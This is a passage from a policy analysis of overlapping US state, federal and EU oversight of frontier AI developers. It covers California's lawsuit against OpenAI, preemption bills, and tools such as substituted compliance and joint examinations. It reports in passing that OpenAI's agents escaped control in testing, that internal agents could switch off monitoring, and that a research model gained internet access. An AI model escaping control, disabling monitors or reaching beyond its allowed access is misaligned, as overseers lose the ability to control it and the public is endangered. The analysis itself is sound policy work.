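This is closer to duplication than to the free-riding in Gailmard's model, because a subpoena is easy to send and the company does most of the work of answering it. Attorneys general may also welcome the publicity. Checking the answers takes more work, and authorities may still free-ride on that. The EU unit that holds the new enforcement powers had 36 people in August, according to The Next Web.

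METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, produced the most detailed outside account so far, with OpenAI's agreement and within limits it set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or how well it responded. If several authorities rely mainly on this report, none will learn from it what OpenAI's managers knew in May.

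### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. He did not rely on SB 53. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards and misled the public about its safety. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered his subpoenas with little more than public information. He wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI return profits and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

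OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It pointed to its published reports, its strengthened safeguards and its new framework for disclosing such incidents (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $200,000, which would be too little to influence OpenAI. If each of a million Californians who relied on a misleading safety promise counts as one, the total is $2.5 billion, which could far exceed the harm. Other states could also sue over the same statements.

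Bonta's use of older laws supports the case for having several kinds of legal authority. The frontier law did not require a report, but consumer law still let his office demand documents and go to court. New York and Illinois could not have filled this gap because they share California's definition, whereas consumer law uses different ones.

This approach risks discouraging disclosure, because part of the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its October disclosure that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than those that don't. By late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large developers to have disclosed that their models had escaped, though others' models may have escaped too. A developer that learns from this case to publish less would be harder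 to regulate. Requiring all developers to report would remove the advantage of publishing less. Bonta would answer that OpenAI's openness was selective, which a court has yet to decide.

### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI slowed some of its work before any court or regulator ordered it to. It announced in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also stopped some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks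 on its own. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These pauses probably cost more than any penalty under the state frontier laws. If a month's delay would cost our hypothetical company $83 million, 11 days would cost about $30 million, ten times what the three states together could fine it for one missed report each. So OpenAI had strong reasons to act that did not come from those laws. It was preparing to go public, it had customers to reassure, and its own staff had seen the models escape. Investigations were also under way, but nobody outside the company can say how much they influenced its decision.

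Overall, the evidence is consistent with OpenAI having weak incentives before the attack. It faced no clear duty to report, and Bonta alleges that it ignored signs of escape for weeks. The number of investigations grew quickly afterwards and could still become excessive. The authorities' publicly known demands are compatible, and OpenAI could satisfy all of them by securing its tests and describing those tests accurately. It is too soon to tell whether the investigations will make OpenAI's models safer, because no court has ruled on Bonta's claims and OpenAI changed its procedures while the cases were at an early stage.

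### The separate lawsuits over ChatGPT

Eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over a different matter, the harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users. They say the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

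Florida sued first, on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure in the other case.

These suits concern a product on sale to the public, while Bonta's concerns tests inside the company, so penalties in both would not punish the same conduct twice. The ChatGPT suits do overlap with one another. For example, if several states ask OpenAI to give up the same nationwide profits, it could have to pay them out more than once. The states could also ask for different changes to one chatbot, such as different age checks or different responses to a user in crisis, though these would conflict only if no single version could meet them all.

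## How can regulators be coordinated, and what does each way cost?

No authority is responsible for adding up the demands that attorneys general, the AI Office and data protection authorities place on an AI developer. Governments can override some of the laws, put one body in charge of all the regulation, or have regulators accept each other's reports, take each other's fines into account, or work together. Each option reduces the burden of overlap, but most also reduce the protection the laws provide.

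### Displacing state laws

Federal preemption of state laws can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less.

Suppose the strictest state requires 80 hours of testing before a release, the other states require 50, and a new federal law requires 60. A developer that follows the strictest rule everywhere now does 80 hours. It would still do 80 if the federal law were a floor, which states can exceed, but only 60 if it were a ceiling, which they can't. If no state required more than 50, either kind of federal law would raise testing to 60. A ceiling therefore lowers protection only if some state is stricter than the federal government or would later become so.

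Most federal proposals so far have been ceilings. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a narrower discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, which means what a company does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough. States would keep their laws on how companies offer and use AI after release, and laws that apply to every business. The draft would probably not have stopped California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general consumer and nuisance law.

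In return, the draft would create federal duties modelled on the state ones. Every six months, an auditor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would judge whether a large developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate, whereas Illinois's audit will only check compliance. Fines could reach $1 million a day, including for failing to hire an auditor.

The draft's incident rules are weaker than those in some of the laws it would displace. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers would have 15 days to report, as in California, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, but it leaves out models that deceive their developers.

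The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes narrower limits on state law. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but they could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

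By December, the leading proposals had changed from limiting how strict state laws could be to setting minimum standards that states could exceed. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared these two with a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and found that none of the three would displace stronger state laws.

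| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state laws | Main federal power |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Suspends laws on AI development for three years | Licensed auditors, fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Licensed auditors, temporary suspension of dangerous models |
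| Senate talks, September | Would override state AI laws | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, power to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, November version | Leaves stronger laws standing | Evaluations and power to block, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, December | Leaves stronger laws standing | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Leaves stronger laws standing | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, power to block |

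None of these is law. Of the three current bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new FRONTIER Act. The Senate talks involve the Republican majority leader, so a ceiling could return. The talks had produced no public text by mid-September, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters account that relied mostly on unnamed aides.

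### Is a federal ceiling a good trade?

Supporters of a ceiling say that one national standard would spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office made this case for the July bill, saying it would give developers "clear rules of the road". According to a letter to the Commerce Department on the office website of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, New York's law reaches any model "developed, deployed, or operated" even partly in the state, which makes New York a de facto national regulator.

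The patchwork argument is weak against the frontier laws, because the three states share a template and complying with all of them would cost our hypothetical company less than 0.02% of its revenue. The letter also objects to annual audits, which the final New York law does not require. Its point about New York's reach is harder to answer. If a developer follows New York's rule everywhere, Texans are affected by a law their own legislators had no part in writing. They lose little if the rule only makes developers publish more, but could lose more if it keeps a useful product off the market.

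A better argument for federal law, made by Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, is that states lack the staff and experience to write detailed technical rules. California can punish a company for publishing no safety framework, but it cannot make xAI expand its bare-bones one. Bullock also expects Illinois's auditors to compete by being lenient, because the developers will pay them. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards for their work and withdraw licences. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department's current leadership would make this a priority, but thinks the legal powers would still be useful later.

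Even so, Bullock opposes the June draft as written. He would consider it a very reasonable compromise if it displaced only the three frontier laws in exchange for stronger federal versions. But he expects courts to apply the clause to state laws based on their effects. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same logic, a state rule on chatbots could be struck down if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models.

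Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's new AI law and a Texas law against building systems that make child sexual abuse material, and that it might displace several states' laws on chatbots and children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected it to displace fewer laws: the three frontier laws, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks.

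Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". The greatest loss would be laws that states have not yet passed. Bullock argues that the frontier laws were only a foundation, and that states would otherwise pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but Congress has been much slower than the states so far. CSIS notes, however, that the stricter state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror what companies already did. If that continued, a ceiling would do less harm than Carson fears.

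Timing is another risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that a federal law could displace state laws at once while the testing methods and certified assessors meant to replace them take years to put in place. The June draft allows a year before the first audit. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, federal audits would have had to start by 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's begin, leaving no gap in required audits. But CAISI would first have had to write rules and license auditors. The audit section and the ban on state laws would both end in January 2030 unless Congress renewed them. By then, a developer would have gone through about four federal audits, compared with two under Illinois law.

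Privacy groups object to anyone but Congress making this trade. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, including the FTC's.

A federal floor preserves state laws, but it does not simplify the developer's obligations. If the MONITOR Act passed and the state laws stayed, the developer would answer to a new federal office as well as to California, New York and Illinois. A floor also would not end a dispute like the one between Colorado and the FTC, where neither demand is a stricter version of the other.

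### Giving one body the task

In mid-2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that all three want independent testing before release and a single body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts dangerous models. They also want the United States to lead, rather than have states or countries set separate rules.

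The heads of three AI companies disagree about the powers a coordinating body should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, like the one that certifies aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund and the government oversees, and would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would use access to models and markets as leverage.

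A single regulator prevents free-riding because it cannot leave an audit to another agency. If it is responsible for several goals, such as safety and privacy, it also has to settle conflicts between them before it tells a company what to do. But no second regulator checks its decisions, and a company that wants to hide a bad result has to win over only one set of officials. The three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts to get through a demanding certification process, while start-ups do not. Critics quoted by The Next Web therefore fear that the rules would protect the biggest laboratories from competition.

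The gains also depend on keeping other authorities out. Bernheim and Whinston found that a shared intermediary works only if the principals cannot bypass it. A new AI regulator would not by itself stop another department from restricting a model the way the government did to Anthropic with export controls in June 2026.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses this case by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The exclusivity clause would coordinate federal agencies, which no state law can do, but it would not bind the FTC on consumer protection or the states on anything outside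 catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department failed to act on an imminent catastrophic risk, no other federal body could restrict a model because of it.

The AI Office is already the EU's single enforcer for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would also make it the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer's chatbot would then have one AI Act supervisor instead of a national authority in each of 27 countries.

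The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. Many of the rules such a supervisor would enforce therefore do not apply yet. Data protection authorities also keep their separate powers, so even Europe's single body covers only the AI Act.

### Accepting another regulator's report

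Substituted compliance, which American bank supervisors use when they accept each other's examinations, leaves every regulator in place but spares the company duplicate work. California's SB 53 has the most developed version for frontier AI. It works in three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's.
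2. A developer tells the office that it will comply by meeting the federal standard.
3. California then treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks California law.

The federal standard does not have to require a report to California, so the state could give up its own copy of the report but still punish a developer for failing to file it. New York and Illinois have similar clauses.

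No federal reporting law exists for states to designate as equivalent, and the bills show that equivalence can be hard to judge. The June draft's 15-day deadline matches California's but is five times as long as New York's and Illinois's, so those two states could reasonably refuse it. Its definition of an incident is broader than the states' in one respect and narrower in another, so even California would have to decide whether those differences balance out. The July FRONTIER Act restored the incident category for models that deceive their developers, which would make that decision easier.

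The states could also accept each other's reports, which none of the three laws now allows. If one set of documents satisfied all three, our company would save up to two thirds of the estimated $850,000 cost of complying separately, or about $570,000 a year, which is 0.003% of its revenue. The benefit would be larger in an emergency, when the few people who understand what a model did would otherwise have to explain it to several offices on different schedules.

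The main danger of substitution is accepting a weak standard. A state that relied on a lax federal audit would take on its mistakes, as medicines agencies do when they rely on each other. Substitution also doesn't help when two rules contradict each other, because no single report can show compliance with both.

### Counting each other's fines

Authorities can keep separate investigations and still limit the total penalty. In May 2018, Rod Rosenstein, then the US deputy attorney general, announced a policy against "piling on", a football term for jumping on a player who has already been tackled. Under the policy, federal prosecutors should coordinate with each other and consider what a company is paying to other federal, state, local and foreign authorities for the same misconduct. They may still seek additional penalties if the conduct was especially bad, if waiting for other authorities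 would cause delay, or if the company was slow to disclose the misconduct. Companies cannot enforce the policy in court.

The Justice Department applied the approach that September to Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, over bribery. It set a total penalty of $853 million and credited 80% of it to Brazil. The department and the US Securities and Exchange Commission took 10% each.

In the EU, a company has a legal right not to face punishment twice for the same offence, and the Court of Justice explained its limits in two judgments on 22 March 2022. In *bpost*, Belgium's postal regulator had fined the national postal company €2.3 million over its discounts, a fine that a court later annulled. The competition authority then fined it €37.4 million for the same discounts. The court allowed two sets of proceedings on the same facts if three conditions hold:

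- Clear rules let the company predict that both authorities may act.
- The authorities coordinate and act close together in time.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the offence.

In *Nordzucker*, Austria wanted to pursue German sugar producers whose cartel Germany had already punished. The court held that a second country may act on the same conduct for the effects in its own territory if the first decision did not already cover them. This is close to having each state charge only for the harm to its own residents.

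The *bpost* conditions would apply if the AI Office and a data protection authority both fined a developer for one failure. Article 99 of the AI Act requires national authorities to consider fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, requires only that a fine be proportionate. Neither judgment covers fines from outside the EU. The court decided in 2006 that the Commission does not have to subtract penalties a company has paid elsewhere.

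Crediting can also make penalties too small. In the earlier example, five states each have a one-in-five chance of imposing a fine of 100, so the company pays 100 on average. If each state subtracts what others have collected, the company never pays more than 100, but it still pays nothing about a third of the time, and its average payment falls to 67. To restore the average to 100, the states would have to agree to raise the fine to about 149. Crediting therefore works well for publicised incidents that every authority will pursue, but badly for hidden ones. It also gives each state less reason to investigate, because a state that comes second collects nothing.

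The June draft would limit duplicate lawsuits differently, by giving federal cases priority. State attorneys general could sue over breaches of the federal audit rules, but not while a federal case over the same violation was pending, and a new federal case would suspend a state's existing one. If a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision, the state's case could resume. This would prevent double punishment, but it would also let a federal attorney general who wants to go easy on a company suspend stronger state cases by filing a weak one.

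Authorities can avoid both problems by settling together. In 2019, the FTC, the federal consumer finance regulator and nearly all the states settled jointly with the credit bureau Equifax over a data breach. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, including $175 million to the states. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October could seek a similar settlement, which would stop each of them from claiming the same nationwide profits.

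### Agreements between agencies

Regulators can coordinate without any change in their powers. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi's *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) surveys the methods. US agencies can consult each other before deciding, sign agreements that divide up the work, write joint rules, or follow directions from the White House. Freeman and Rossi argue that such tools often work better than merging agencies, because they reduce duplication and inconsistency while keeping each agency's expertise. Agreements between agencies are the most common tool, but courts generally do not enforce them, and nobody systematically tracks whether agencies keep them. The agreement that was supposed to let the FDIC watch over Washington Mutual did little when another agency wanted to keep the FDIC out.

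Joint rules can achieve more. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal highway safety agency wrote matching standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. California, which had special permission to set its own emissions rules, agreed to accept cars that met the federal standards, a form of substituted compliance, so carmakers could sell one fleet nationwide. The combination addressed a conflict that neither federal agency could have ended alone.

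The arrangement depended on political agreement. In 2019, the Trump administration withdrew California's permission while preparing weaker federal standards. When four carmakers agreed with California to meet tougher ones, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the companies, which it later closed. An AI agreement between CAISI and the three states would carry the same risk after any election.

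Britain has a standing body for this, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its competition, data protection and media regulators founded the forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the next year. In 2024, the forum opened a trial service that gave companies informal answers to questions about AI and digital products that involved more than one of the four regulators. Such answers can reveal conflicting requirements before a company launches a product, when they are cheaper to fix. The forum has no powers of its own, so it cannot settle disagreements between its members.

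### Examining a company together

Bank supervisors share some inspection work. Since 1977, American federal bank regulators have jointly reviewed large loans that several banks share. They grade each loan once, and the grade applies at every bank that holds part of it. State regulators have begun to replace their separate examinations of the largest money-transfer companies with one examination by a joint team. California, New York and Illinois could likewise review a developer's safety framework together.

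A joint review would improve safety only if it caught more faults than separate reviews. If each of three state offices alone would catch a serious fault 30% of the time, and each gathered its own evidence, at least one would catch it 66% of the time. A joint team could do better than that if proper testing needs a group of specialists that no single state employs, which seems likely for frontier models. It would not if the three offices simply read the same auditor's report together. Unlike alternating examinations, joint reviews include the strictest office every time, though it may have to compromise on the grade.

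In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of government AI testing institutes. Several of the institutes have since tested the same models together to compare their methods, which resembles the early work on common standards for drug trials. But most of the institutes have no power to regulate, and members' interests can conflict. For example, the White House asked developers not to share new models with the British institute.

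The table matches each arrangement to the three ways in which incentives can go wrong.

| Arrangement | Weak incentives | Conflicting incentives | Excessive incentives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | Helps only if federal law is stricter than the states would be | Ends conflicts with states on the subjects it covers | Removes duplicate state duties | Stricter state laws, including future ones |
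| Federal floor | Helps where states are lax | Little help | Can add another regulator | No simpler for the developer |
| Single body | Ends free-riding, but only one regulator to capture | Settles conflicts between goals it controls | Sets one total if other authorities cannot act | No second opinion |
| Substituted compliance | No help, and harmful if the accepted standard is lax | No help | Removes duplicate reports | The regulator's own information |
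| Crediting of penalties | Can make them weaker when cases are rare | No help | Limits the total fine | Less reason to investigate |
| Agreements and joint rules | Help if agencies divide the work and do it | Help while agencies agree | Reduce duplication | Easily abandoned |
| Joint examinations | Help when specialists are scarce | Little help | Replace several inspections with one | Less independent evidence |
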